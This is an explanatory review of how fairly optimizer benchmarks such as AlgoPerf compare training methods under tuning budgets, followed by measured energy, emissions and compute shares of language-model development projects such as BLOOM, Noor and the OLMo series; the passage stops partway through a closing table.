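An AlgoPerf entry consists of an optimizer, a learning-rate schedule, a regularisation strength, and a way of choosing batches of data. Entrants cannot change the networks or the data processing. The first version had eight workloads, which covered predicting clicks on adverts, reconstructing MRI scans, recognising photographs (two networks), transcribing speech (two networks), predicting properties of molecules, and translation. Every official run used the same kind of machine, with eight Nvidia V100 GPUs.

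An entry's result on a workload is the time it takes to reach a target score on held-out data. Dahl and colleagues chose this measure because the learning curves of two methods often cross. In one example, two Adam runs on ImageNet swapped the lead several times, so which was faster depended on when training counted as finished. To set each target, they ran 200 trials of each of four standard optimizers, with three quarters of the time entrants would get. They then reran the best setting with 20 seeds and took the median score, so that one lucky run could not set the target.

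Entrants choose between two sets of rules. Under the external tuning rules, they supply one search space for all the workloads, or a fixed list of settings. The organisers run 20 trials per workload and keep the fastest time. They do this five times and use the median. Under the self-tuning rules, an entry gets one run per workload in each of five repeats. The time limit is three times as long, and any tuning the entry does counts towards its time. Most self-tuning entries use the same settings for every workload.

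Using one group of settings for every workload worsens results on some of them. Dahl and colleagues ran 100 settings of each of four optimizers on all eight workloads and looked for the setting whose worst result was least bad. The best they found was for NAdamW, which adds Nesterov momentum to AdamW, the version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights. It still did 17% worse on one workload than a setting tuned for that workload. The best setting for ordinary momentum did 24% worse on its worst workload.

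A time-to-target benchmark also avoids a less obvious unfairness. Dahl and colleagues trained the same image network with AdamW for 186,666 and 233,333 steps and got median errors of 22.7% and 22.6%. A researcher who wants the best score will choose the longer run. If someone else then reports a method that reaches the same error in 20% less time, the gain may come entirely from tuning for speed.

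### Turning times into a score

For each workload, AlgoPerf divides an entry's time by the time of the fastest entry, which gives a ratio $r$ of 1 or more. A performance profile plots, for every factor $\tau$, the share of workloads on which the entry finished within $\tau$ times the fastest time. The score is the area under this plot between $\tau = 1$ and $\tau = 4$, divided by 3 so that a perfect entry gets 1. The area works out as a simple average over the $n$ workloads:

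$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\ \frac{4 - r_w}{3}\right)$$

An entry scores $(4 \times 1 + 2 \times \tfrac{2}{3})/8 \approx 0.67$ if it is fastest on four of eight workloads, takes twice the fastest time on two and misses the target on the other two.

An entry that misses a target gets no credit for that workload, the same as one that takes four times as long as the winner. This favours entries that work on every workload over entries that are very fast on a few. Scores are relative, so adding or removing a competitor can change them. In the first competition, one entry trained the molecule network so quickly that several others took more than four times as long and got no credit for that workload.

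### Twenty trials each, with different search spaces

Before the competition, Dahl and colleagues tested their own baselines with 20 trials each and three kinds of search space. Two were ranges, one with momentum tuned and one with it fixed at its usual value. The third was a list of 20 settings that had each done well on at least one workload.

| Optimizer | Ranges, momentum fixed | Ranges, momentum tuned | List of 20 settings |
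|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| NAdamW | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary momentum | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |

NAdamW ties with AdamW in the first column and does much better in the second. The two momentum methods get nothing from ranges. Their good settings differ so much between workloads that the ranges had to be wide, so most points inside them were bad. The list did better partly because it already contained information about the eight workloads.

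Dahl and colleagues also gave AdamW two search spaces, one inside the other, that both look reasonable. With 20 trials, the narrow one did better on all eight workloads. On one of the workloads with a larger gap, its median error was 22.0%, against 23.6% for the wide one. On a logarithmic scale, the narrow range covers about 39% of the wide one for the learning rate and 25% for weight decay, so only about two of the 20 trials in the wide space land inside the narrow one. A researcher could weaken a baseline without noticing by choosing too wide a search space.

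AlgoPerf treats the search space as part of the submitted training algorithm, so a poor search space counts as a flaw in the algorithm.

### The first competition

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of the first competition, which attracted ten teams. To save compute, the organisers had cut the external search from 20 trials to 5 and scored entries on validation targets alone. The table lists some of the entries. Each of the two sets of rules had its own NAdamW baseline, and scores are not comparable between them.

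| Entry | Rules | Score | Average time saved against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | External | 0.78 | 28% |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | External | 0.71 | 27% |
| Generalized Adam | External | 0.64 | 11% |
| Baseline | External | 0.57 | |
| CASPR Adaptive | External | 0.47 | 24% |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | Self-tuning | 0.85 | 8% |
| Baseline | Self-tuning | 0.82 | |

Distributed Shampoo, from a team at Meta, multiplies each layer's gradient by matrices that capture how the gradients of different weights vary together, whereas Adam scales the update to each weight separately. Schedule-Free AdamW averages the weights during training instead of lowering the learning rate on a planned schedule, so the user need not decide in advance how long to train.

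MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs AlgoPerf, announced the two winners as 28% and 8% faster. These figures are average time savings over the eight workloads. An entry that missed a target counts as finishing at the time limit, which overstates the savings of entries that fail. CASPR Adaptive, for example, earned credit on only four workloads but has the third-largest saving. It ranks eighth on the benchmark score, which gives no credit for a missed target.

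There is good evidence that Shampoo beats a tuned NAdamW, since it was faster on every workload where their results could be distinguished. The evidence that it beats Schedule-Free AdamW is weaker, because their average times were within 2% of each other and Schedule-Free AdamW would have won if the organisers had left out the molecule workload. Shampoo also took more than twice as long as the fastest entry on translation, and no entry reached all eight targets.

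Under the external-tuning rules, Shampoo took about 24% less time than the self-tuning version of Schedule-Free AdamW on the seven workloads that both could train. But those rules count only the fastest of five trials. Even if a team ran all five at once and stopped the other four as soon as one succeeded, it would use about $5 \times 0.76 = 3.8$ times as much machine time as the single self-tuning run. Shampoo therefore suits a team with idle machines and a deadline, but probably not one paying for electricity, unless it can reuse the settings.

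The competition itself used about 49,000 hours on eight-GPU machines, or 394,000 GPU-hours, more than one and a half times what Strubell and colleagues had logged for the whole grammar project. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended shorter time limits, three repeats instead of five, and dropping the altered versions of the workloads. The organisers had drawn these versions at random after entries closed to catch methods that only worked on the published workloads, but leaving them out of the scoring barely changed the ranking.

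### The 2026 round, without outside tuning

Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, compared 13 entries under the self-tuning rules only. They used newer GPUs, added a language model as a ninth workload, and cut the time limit to 1.5 times the limit for external tuning. An improved Schedule-Free AdamW came first with a score of 0.57, reaching six of the nine targets.

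Second place went to an entry named after AdEMAMix, an optimizer that blends the usual short-term average of past gradients with a much longer one. The entry was set to phase in the longer average over 500,000 steps, but the workloads were planned for only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps. The longer average was barely used, so the entry was in effect a very well-tuned AdamW, although anyone who read only the names on the leaderboard would have credited AdEMAMix. A version that really used the longer average came twelfth.

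Two versions of Muon, an optimizer that several laboratories have adopted for language models, came sixth and tenth. Muon treats the weights between two layers as one matrix and adjusts each update so that it is about equally strong in every direction of that matrix. The two versions differed in code and settings, which Kasimbeg and colleagues swapped separately. Sharing Muon's extra calculations among the GPUs raised its score by 0.02 to 0.04, and changing the settings raised it by 0.09 to 0.11.

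To measure how much each optimizer depends on tuning, they ran 100 settings of four optimizers on all nine workloads. They scored each setting by dividing the time limit by the time it took to reach the target, so a score of 1 means it reached the target at the limit. For runs that fell a little short of the target, they extrapolated the time.

| Optimizer | Best single setting for all workloads | Best setting for each workload | Share of settings that scored 0.2 or less |
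|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 | 70% |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 | 71% |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 | 1% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 | 85% |

Muon is clearly the best of the four optimizers when tuned separately for each workload, but slightly behind NAdamW when one setting is used for all nine workloads. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues found the same kind of reversal for Adam and SGD.

DiLoCo, which runs AdamW for a while and then takes a larger step in the direction of the accumulated change, came last on the leaderboard but had the highest expected score with five trials or fewer. That makes it look very easy to tune, but its search ranges were narrow. The top of its learning rate range was 3.3 times the bottom, compared with 500 times for NAdamW and 1,000 times for Muon. The runs also fixed the momentum of the inner AdamW and tried only momentum values from 0.75 to 0.85 for the larger steps.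 These narrow ranges could explain most of the difference in failure rates. Kasimbeg and colleagues caution that optimizers with more hyperparameters are at a disadvantage in a search of limited size, but the width of the ranges matters too.

### Evenly tuned optimizers for language models

AlgoPerf spreads its compute over many kinds of network. Other work concentrates on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from raw text. Since about 2023, papers have proposed a series of optimizers that supposedly train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

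Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested these claims in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Many of the papers had taken their AdamW baseline from the published recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW train up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer that only matched a properly tuned AdamW could therefore have appeared to double the training speed.

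They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers the same way, changing one hyperparameter at a time, keeping the best value, and repeating the cycle until nothing improved. They did this separately for six combinations of model size and amount of training data. Sharing settings between optimizers would have been unfair, since the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a fairly similar method.

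No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. Those that scale each weight separately, as Adam does, averaged less than 1.2 times AdamW's speed. Matrix-based optimizers, such as Muon and SOAP, reached about 1.3 times its speed on models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times on models of 1.2 billion, the largest size tested.

That last figure needs care for two reasons. First, Wen and colleagues measured speed mainly by how much text a model needs to reach a given loss, and matrix-based optimizers take longer per step. They cite work showing that good code can keep the extra time below 10%, but if it were close to 10%, a 1.1-fold saving in text would save almost no time. Second, they extrapolated the settings for 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models instead of running a full search. Some of the decline with size may reflect poorly fitting settings,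 although AdamW's settings were also extrapolated. These experiments cannot show whether the gain keeps shrinking at the far larger sizes of commercial models.

Careful tuning on both sides did not produce agreement. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025), another large comparison, found that AdEMAMix and MARS, which both average out noise in the gradients, did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned runs used 20,000 to 100,000 tokens per step, where gradients are noisy and averaging helps, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. In the larger runs, where the batch sizes were closer, Semenov and colleagues had carried over some learning rates from smaller models, and these were two to eight times lower than the ones Wen and colleagues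 found best. This explanation is plausible, but Wen and colleagues are a party to the disagreement and describe their work on it as an initial investigation.

Run length also matters. Semenov and colleagues found that SOAP beat AdEMAMix in long runs when both kept the settings chosen on 16,000-step runs. After they raised one of AdEMAMix's averaging settings from 0.999 to 0.9999, AdEMAMix beat SOAP. The same change made almost no difference to SOAP.

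Later researchers can reuse a well-tuned baseline once it is public. Li, Fan and Li (2026), in *Variance-Adaptive Muon*, tested two modified versions of Muon that damp the noisier parts of each update. They followed the protocols of both earlier studies and ran their versions with the settings tuned for ordinary Muon. One version reached Muon's final loss on a 1.2-billion-parameter model 1.33 times as fast, measured in steps. The result is valid under Dodge and colleagues' rule for unequal budgets, because the tuning favored the baseline.

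### Muon and AdamW on three kinds of budget

Budgets can be set in text, time or trials, and an optimizer that wins under one can lose under another. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon and AdamW under all three, using two small language models, with 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters, and a 2.7-million-parameter image classifier. The classifier was trained on two versions of CIFAR-100, one with equal numbers of images per class and one in which the most common class had about 100 times as many images as the rarest.

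Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 candidate settings for each optimizer on each workload, in short runs with one seed. They retrained with each winning setting at full length, using five new seeds, and looked at the test set only after fixing everything else. The equal-time column below compares validation loss averaged over training.

| Workload | Test loss after the same amount of data | Validation loss over the same training time |
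|---|---|---|
| Language, 17.7 million parameters | Muon 4.8% lower | AdamW ahead by 7.0% |
| Language, 33.6 million parameters | Muon 7.0% lower | AdamW ahead by 3.4% |
| Images, equal classes | Muon 11.5% lower | Muon ahead by 19.7% |
| Images, unequal classes | Muon 26.0% lower | Muon ahead by 22.3% |

After the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. This is strong evidence for these particular settings, but weaker evidence than 20 independent wins would be, because the five runs on each workload share settings from a single search.

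Comparing the optimizers by training time changed the result because Muon processed data at only 34% to 47% of AdamW's speed. Its update calculations took 56% to 70% of the training time, against 6% to 9% for AdamW. Muon still beat AdamW on images because it learned much more from each example, but it did not beat AdamW on text.

Akhtar and colleagues modeled a limited tuning budget by simulating a researcher who can try only some of the 23 candidates, picked at random. The figures measure how much worse, on average, the best of those candidates is than the best of all 23 for the same optimizer.

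| Candidates tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

With one random hyperparameter candidate, Muon loses about 6 points more than AdamW. This exceeds Muon's 3% to 4% lead in validation loss on the language models at equal data, so an unlucky Muon user could easily end up behind. With ten candidates, the difference hardly matters.

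A real user would probably do better with Muon than the first row suggests. The 23 candidates included some extreme values, added to check that the best setting was not at the edge of the range. The winning Muon learning rates were also the same on all four workloads, 0.01 for the matrices and 0.0003 for the remaining weights, which AdamW updates, so a user could start from those published values instead of choosing at random.

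Akhtar and colleagues say that their time results do not carry over to large models. They used one GPU and Muon's reference code, and in the language models AdamW updated most of the weights even in the Muon runs. They cite a study of an 8-billion-parameter model in which Muon slowed training much less. In their own single-seed test, cutting Muon's matrix calculation from five rounds to three saved 22% of the training time and made the loss only 0.7% worse. They also chose the settings that learned the most from a given amount of data and reused them in the comparison by time, so neither optimizer was tuned for speed.

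### A budget that nobody enforced

Fixing a budget in advance does not help if one method exceeds it. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found this problem in their own work on Orcetra, a program that searches automatically for a good model for a table of data. With a nominal budget of 60 seconds per data set, Orcetra beat two established programs, AutoGluon and FLAML, on 57.1% of 513 data sets. AutoGluon won 21.6% and FLAML 10.9%. These programs mostly fit decision trees and other conventional models, not deep networks, but the errors could occur in any search.

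Orcetra checked the clock only before starting each trial, so a trial that started at 59 seconds could run for as long as it needed. Orcetra used a median of 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. Orcetra also scored every trial on the test set and reported the best result, while the other systems chose their models using training data.

Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults, gave each program an equal share of the machine, and reran part of the collection. On those data sets, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, about what three equally good programs would each get. No difference between Orcetra and either rival remained statistically significant.

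The rerun also recorded what the old selection rule would have reported, which made it possible to separate the causes. Choosing on the test set accounted for only 4.8 of the 25 points, which fits the small average gains that Fregonara and colleagues measured from test-set tuning. Unequal compute accounted for most of the rest, and a table of scores would not have shown the overrun.

How much computation fits in a time budget also depends on what else the computer is doing. In a later run on a more heavily loaded machine, the two rivals scored worse while Orcetra's scores mostly stayed the same. When Zhang and Zhao first merged all their result files, the rivals' worse scores raised Orcetra's share of wins to 61.2%, although Orcetra had not improved.

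### What an equal number of trials leaves unequal

Most fair-comparison rules count trials because that is easy to do, but equal numbers of trials can take very different amounts of computing time. In Akhtar and colleagues' study, both optimizers had 23 candidates. At the speeds they measured in the full runs, 23 Muon trials take as long as roughly 50 to 70 AdamW trials. A comparison at a fixed number of GPU-hours would have given AdamW more candidates. AlgoPerf handles this better because a slow optimizer gets a worse time, but its external tuning rules still don't count the time spent on four of every five trials.

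Equal counts do not make search spaces equal either, as the AdamW ranges and the DiLoCo result show. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this about their own candidates. Identical ranges would not help, because they can favour one optimizer, as Choi and colleagues pointed out. AlgoPerf makes the entrant responsible for the ranges, which works well for a person choosing a ready-made method but less well for a scientist who wants to know whether an update rule is better in itself. The momentum methods' scores rose from 0 to 0.23 when Dahl and colleagues replaced the ranges with a list, without any change to the update rules.

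Prior knowledge is the hardest of the three to equalise. AlgoPerf publishes its workloads, so a team can run thousands of trials on them before submitting a single search space or setting, and the score does not include that effort. Like Choi and colleagues, Dahl and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure it, but they argue that it does no harm if the resulting method also works on new problems. This is a good argument, since a default setting found by one large search can save everyone else a search, but it requires a test on problems the entrants have not seen. The altered workloads were a mild test of this kind, and the 2026 round did not use them. For a newcomer with a different kind of network, an AlgoPerf ranking is therefore a guide to what to try first, and the learning rate will probably still need tuning.

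## 2025 to 2026: measured energy of whole projects, and what must be disclosed

The AlgoPerf organisers could report how much computing their competition used because they ran every trial themselves. Teams that build large language models rarely publish such a total. Any figure they give usually covers only the final training run. It leaves out development compute, which is everything used before that run, including hyperparameter searches, tests of different data, ablations (runs with one component removed to measure its effect) and failed runs. In 2022, two projects made estimates that covered more than the final run. Since 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, have published measurements for two generations of its models.

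### BLOOM and Noor

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters that BigScience, an international collaboration, trained on the French supercomputer Jean Zay. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced it, the final run used 433 MWh and emitted 25 tonnes of CO2e. The collaboration estimated that this run produced about 37% of the emissions from all its computing on Jean Zay, and that intermediate training runs, model evaluation and other processes produced the rest. By that estimate, the whole project emitted about 68 tonnes, 2.7 times as much as the final run. For OPT, another large language model, the developers had estimated total emissions at roughly twice those of the final run.

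These emissions are low for the energy used because French electricity is mostly nuclear. At 58 grams per kWh, it emits about a sixth as much as the Texas electricity in the 2025 and 2026 studies. An outsider who has to guess the location can get the emissions far wrong. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, which uses public information, estimated 220 tonnes for BLOOM, while published figures are 50 to 80 tonnes. It attributes the difference to its assumptions about location and electricity. The published range is probably above 25 tonnes because it includes hardware manufacturing and idle machines, which Luccioni and colleagues counted in a separate study of BLOOM.

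Noor is a family of four Arabic language models with up to 13 billion parameters, built by a research institute in Abu Dhabi and a French company. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2022) tried to count the carbon emissions from the whole project, including its flights.

| Part of the project | Electricity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development runs | 10.7 MWh | 0.65 t |
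| Final training of the four models | 41.6 MWh | 23.8 t |
| Storing and moving data | 3.5 MWh | 4.2 t |
| Processing data | 2.4 MWh | 1.0 t |
| Staff computers | 1.0 MWh | 0.4 t |
| Flights between Paris and Abu Dhabi | | 6.4 t |

In the research runs, the team trained models of 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters to choose the tokenization, data and hyperparameters, and to predict how larger models would perform. These runs used 18% of the project's electricity but caused only 2% of its emissions, because the team ran them in Luxembourg, where electricity emitted 60 grams per kWh. It trained the three larger models in the United Arab Emirates, where electricity emitted 600 grams per kWh. At that rate, the research runs would have emitted about 6.4 tonnes, as much as the flights.

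Lakim and colleagues estimated these figures by multiplying GPU-hours by the chips' rated maximum power. They calculated the GPU-hours for final training from the size of the models and the data. They expected the research budget to grow roughly in proportion to model size.

### 813 development runs

Morrison, Na and colleagues used power logs instead of such assumptions. They studied the OLMo models, which have 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. In each run they recorded the GPU power of one eight-GPU machine and multiplied it by the number of machines. The development runs tested different starting weights, hyperparameters, data mixtures and ways of stabilising training. They believed they were the first to report the environmental impact of developing a large language model.

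| Model size | Development runs | GPU-hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 20 | 29,000 | 19 MWh |
| 1 billion | 227 | 164,000 | 109 MWh |
| 7 billion | 375 | 269,000 | 196 MWh |
| 13 billion | 156 | 191,000 | 116 MWh |
| Mixture of experts | 35 | 27,000 | 19 MWh |
| Total | 813 | 680,000 | 459 MWh |

A mixture of experts activates only part of its network for each token, in this case 1 billion of 7 billion parameters.

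The 813 runs emitted 159 tonnes of CO2e. The average run for the 7-billion-parameter models used about half a megawatt-hour, while the final run of OLMo 2 7B used 157 megawatt-hours, about 300 times as much. The team must have stopped most of these experiments long before the end of a full training run. Together, though, the development runs for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models accounted for about 70% of the development impact.

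The final runs used 913 MWh and emitted 312 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Including development and an estimated 22 tonnes from manufacturing the hardware, the total was 493 tonnes. Development used half as much energy as the final runs, compared with 2,000 times as much in the grammar project that Strubell and colleagues logged in 2019.

The split between development and final training depends partly on how runs are labelled. Morrison, Na and colleagues list 13 models as final runs, but the team trained six of them for internal experiments and never released them. Those six used 84 MWh. If they count as development, then development used about two-thirds as much energy as the other seven final runs.

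### Olmo 3: 82% of the compute went to development

Morrison, Smith and Strubell repeated the analysis in 2026 for Olmo 3, the next generation. Its models have 7 or 32 billion parameters, and each size comes in an "Instruct" version that follows instructions and a "Think" version that writes out long reasoning before answering. Final training took 1.49 million GPU-hours and development took 6.85 million, or 82.2% of the 8.34 million total.

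Building these models takes several stages. After pretraining, mid-training continues on a much smaller, carefully chosen dataset. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to problems whose solutions a program can check, and training favours the correct ones. One group of GPUs generates the answers while another updates the weights.

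| Stage | Final runs, GPU-hours | Development, GPU-hours | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, updating weights | 35,605 | 467,444 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | 79,537 | 830,044 | 91.3% |

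Pretraining has the lowest development share only because its final runs are so large. It used more development compute than any other stage, and together with mid-training accounts for 76% of the total. Preference optimisation has one of the highest shares, at 97%, but used only 1% of the development compute. A team that wants to cut its footprint would therefore save little by tuning preference optimisation with less compute.

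Reinforcement learning took 19% of the development compute. It needs so much because the models generate long answers, averaging over 10,000 tokens for the Think models. In the final runs at 32 billion parameters, the stages specific to the Think version used 17 times as much energy as those specific to the Instruct version, and generating answers took 87% of the Think-specific energy. Each trial of a reinforcement-learning hyperparameter requires generating answers again.

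GPU-hours are also a poor guide to energy use at this stage. The GPUs that updated the weights spent about 75% of their time waiting for answers and drew 130 to 220 watts, while the GPUs that generated the answers drew about 600 watts.

For supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the team trained two copies with different learning rates, 0.00005 and 0.00008, and merged them into one model. Morrison, Smith and Strubell count both copies as final training. In an ordinary learning-rate search, the team would have discarded one copy, and its 9,000 GPU-hours would have counted as development.

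In total, the project used about 12.3 GWh and emitted 4,251 tonnes of CO2e.

| Category | Emissions |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 t |
| Development | 2,757 t |
| Generating synthetic training data | 675 t |
| Manufacturing the hardware | 172 t |

The 82.2% excludes synthetic data, which the team produced with other models on the Frontier supercomputer. It is debatable whether this work counts as development. Development's share of the project's energy rises to about 84% if it does, and falls to about 68% if the work is treated as part of making the final models. The 675 tonnes is also less certain than the other operational figures. Morrison, Smith and Strubell assumed that each of Frontier's processors used 200 watts on average, and their result matches a calculation that uses the overhead and carbon intensity of their Texas data centre, although Frontier is located elsewhere.

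### Comparing the two Olmo studies

In the 2025 study, development used 459 MWh and the final runs used 913 MWh, so development was about a third of the total energy. Morrison, Smith and Strubell describe development as having grown from about 50% of total compute in that study to 82%, but the 50% was the ratio of development to the final runs. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* makes a similar mistake when it cites the study for the claim that development can be at least half of the total footprint.

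In 2025, Morrison, Na and colleagues reported 1.65 million GPU-hours, of which development took 680,000, or 41%. That total seems to omit a 7-billion-parameter model trained on LUMI, a hydroelectric-powered supercomputer. If the total included that model, the final runs would have averaged about 780 watts per GPU, more than the 700-watt maximum of the H100 chips used for the rest. The like-for-like change is therefore from 41% to 82% of GPU-hours, or from 33% to 81% of energy. By either measure, development grew faster than the 2026 paper reports. For each unit of energy in the final runs, the team used half a unit on development for the earlier models and 4.3 units for Olmo 3.

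The totals need a different correction because the 2025 study left out server overhead, while the 2026 study included it with the factor of 1.74. Morrison, Smith and Strubell report emissions roughly eight times those of the earlier series. Applying the same factor to the 2025 figures raises the earlier series' emissions from 493 to about 840 tonnes and reduces the increase to about fivefold. Excluding the synthetic data, which has no counterpart in the 2025 figures, reduces it further, to a little over fourfold. The factor does not affect the development shares, because it multiplies development and final runs equally.

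Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute the rise in development's share to the longer pipeline, in which every added stage brings its own hyperparameters, data choices and experiments. That explains part of the rise, but development was already 68.5% of pretraining alone, well above the 41% for the whole earlier project. Another likely reason is that development in the 2025 study was spread over 13 final models, whereas Olmo 3 has two base models. A team that releases more models from the same experiments will report a lower development share.

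### What companies spend on research compute

The largest developers do not publish logs like these, so outsiders have to work from financial data. In an Epoch AI article, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three companies spent on R&D computing with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The figure for the third, OpenAI, comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

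| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

To allow for the delay between training a model and releasing it, Denain and Wu matched each period's spending to models released a quarter later. For the two Chinese companies, they estimated the number of operations that training each model took and converted it to dollars:

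$$\text{Cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

Peak speed is the number of operations a GPU can do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. For pretraining, they assumed 15% to 35% utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

Olmo 3 shows how much those ranges matter. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens took about $1.15 \times 10^{24}$ operations. At the peak speed Denain and Wu use, $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, this would take 324,000 GPU-hours. The run would cost $1.4 million at 35% utilisation and the lowest price, and $6.5 million at 15% utilisation and the highest price. The actual run took 1.05 million GPU-hours, which implies 31% utilisation,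 so the assumed range is reasonable, at least for pretraining on this kind of hardware. For reinforcement learning, the article gives a utilisation range of 5% to 20% and its appendix gives 1% to 10%. Using the lower range would raise the estimated cost of final runs.

The result for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. The company did not disclose enough to calculate the model's training cost, so Denain and Wu put it between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share for final runs to about 12%, with an interval of 6% to 24%. That is a lower bound, because they could not remove Hailuo's research spending from the total. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its disclosed spending covers fees to outside computing providers but not any research on its own hardware. The uncertainties are too large to rank the companies, but they do not overturn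 the main finding that final runs took a minority of the spending at all three.

Denain and Wu also considered whether companies trailing the leaders need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea and Z.ai's does not, so they call the evidence inconclusive.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell cite these estimates, which put 77% to 90% of spending outside final runs, as independent support for their figure of 82.2% for Olmo 3. The agreement is encouraging, but the Olmo 3 figure covers GPU-hours for one family of models. A company's research budget also pays for synthetic data, basic research, models it never releases and experiments for products that are years away.

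### Hours, dollars and operations

Spending and GPU-hours both measure how long a GPU is in use, whether or not it does much work. Denain and Wu point out that research tends to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs, because researchers wait between runs, debug and have jobs fail. Research would therefore account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending, which narrows the gap. Morrison, Smith and Strubell mention the same difference but conclude that it would widen the gap.

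Denain and Wu are right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose Olmo 3's development runs achieved half the utilisation of its final runs. Their share of the operations would be

$$\frac{0.822 \times 0.5}{0.822 \times 0.5 + 0.178} \approx 0.70$$

Development would still account for 70% of operations, compared with 82% of GPU-hours. Its share of operations would fall to half only if its utilisation were less than a quarter of that in the final runs.

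For Olmo 3, dividing energy by GPU-hours gives a rough average of 580 watts per GPU in development and 630 in the final runs, a gap of only 8%. The choice between GPU-hours and energy therefore barely matters when comparing the two stages of this project. These averages don't show how efficient the research was, because a GPU can draw a lot of power while completing few operations. For carbon, energy is the right measure, because a GPU that is waiting for work still uses electricity.

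### Later company disclosures

In October 2026, Anthropic broke down its computing costs in the filing for its planned stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers. That split does not separate experiments from final training runs. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai also has a single category for research compute.

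*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

OpenAI's research energy use in 2025 can be estimated crudely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the company's computing capacity grew from about 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and that it split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. Running the midpoint, 1.25 gigawatts, at full power for a year takes 11 TWh, and research's half is 5.5 TWh. If final runs took 10% of research compute, as in 2024, the rest of research used about 5 TWh, some 400 times as much as the whole Olmo 3 project. The true figure is probably lower, because no fleet runs at full power all year. The 10% share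 may also have changed since 2024. But even if the estimate is several times too high, the measured projects used only a tiny fraction of the energy that these companies use for research, which outsiders cannot measure.

### How much of this is hyperparameter search?

None of these sources reports hyperparameter search separately. Lakim and colleagues combine it with experiments on tokens and data, BLOOM's 63% also includes model evaluation, and both Olmo studies combine it with failed runs, data experiments and ablations. The company figures are broader still. The 2019 grammar project, in which Strubell and colleagues could sort the jobs into 123 grid searches, still comes closest to a separate count.

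Hyperparameter search could account for a fairly small share of the computing in a modern language-model project. When Yang and colleagues tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter model using a small proxy model, the search took about 7% as much computing as the final run. Olmo 3's development took more than four times as much computing as its final runs, so at similar ratios a team could run many such searches and still use most of its development compute for other work. In Olmo 3, mid-training and data mixing took 35% of development compute, largely for experiments on which data to use and in what order.

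This distinction matters less for the reliability of results than for accounting. Researchers choose the proportions of a data mixture before training, usually by comparing scores. Picking the best of 50 mixtures inflates the winner's score just as picking the best of 50 learning rates does, and a rival method tested with one mixture is at the same disadvantage as one tested with a single learning rate.

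Morrison, Smith and Strubell recommend that developers publish at least the ratio of the resources used in development to those used in the final run. The table gives this ratio for the projects above.

| Project | Development relative to final runs | Unit | What development includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | 0.26 | energy | small research models |
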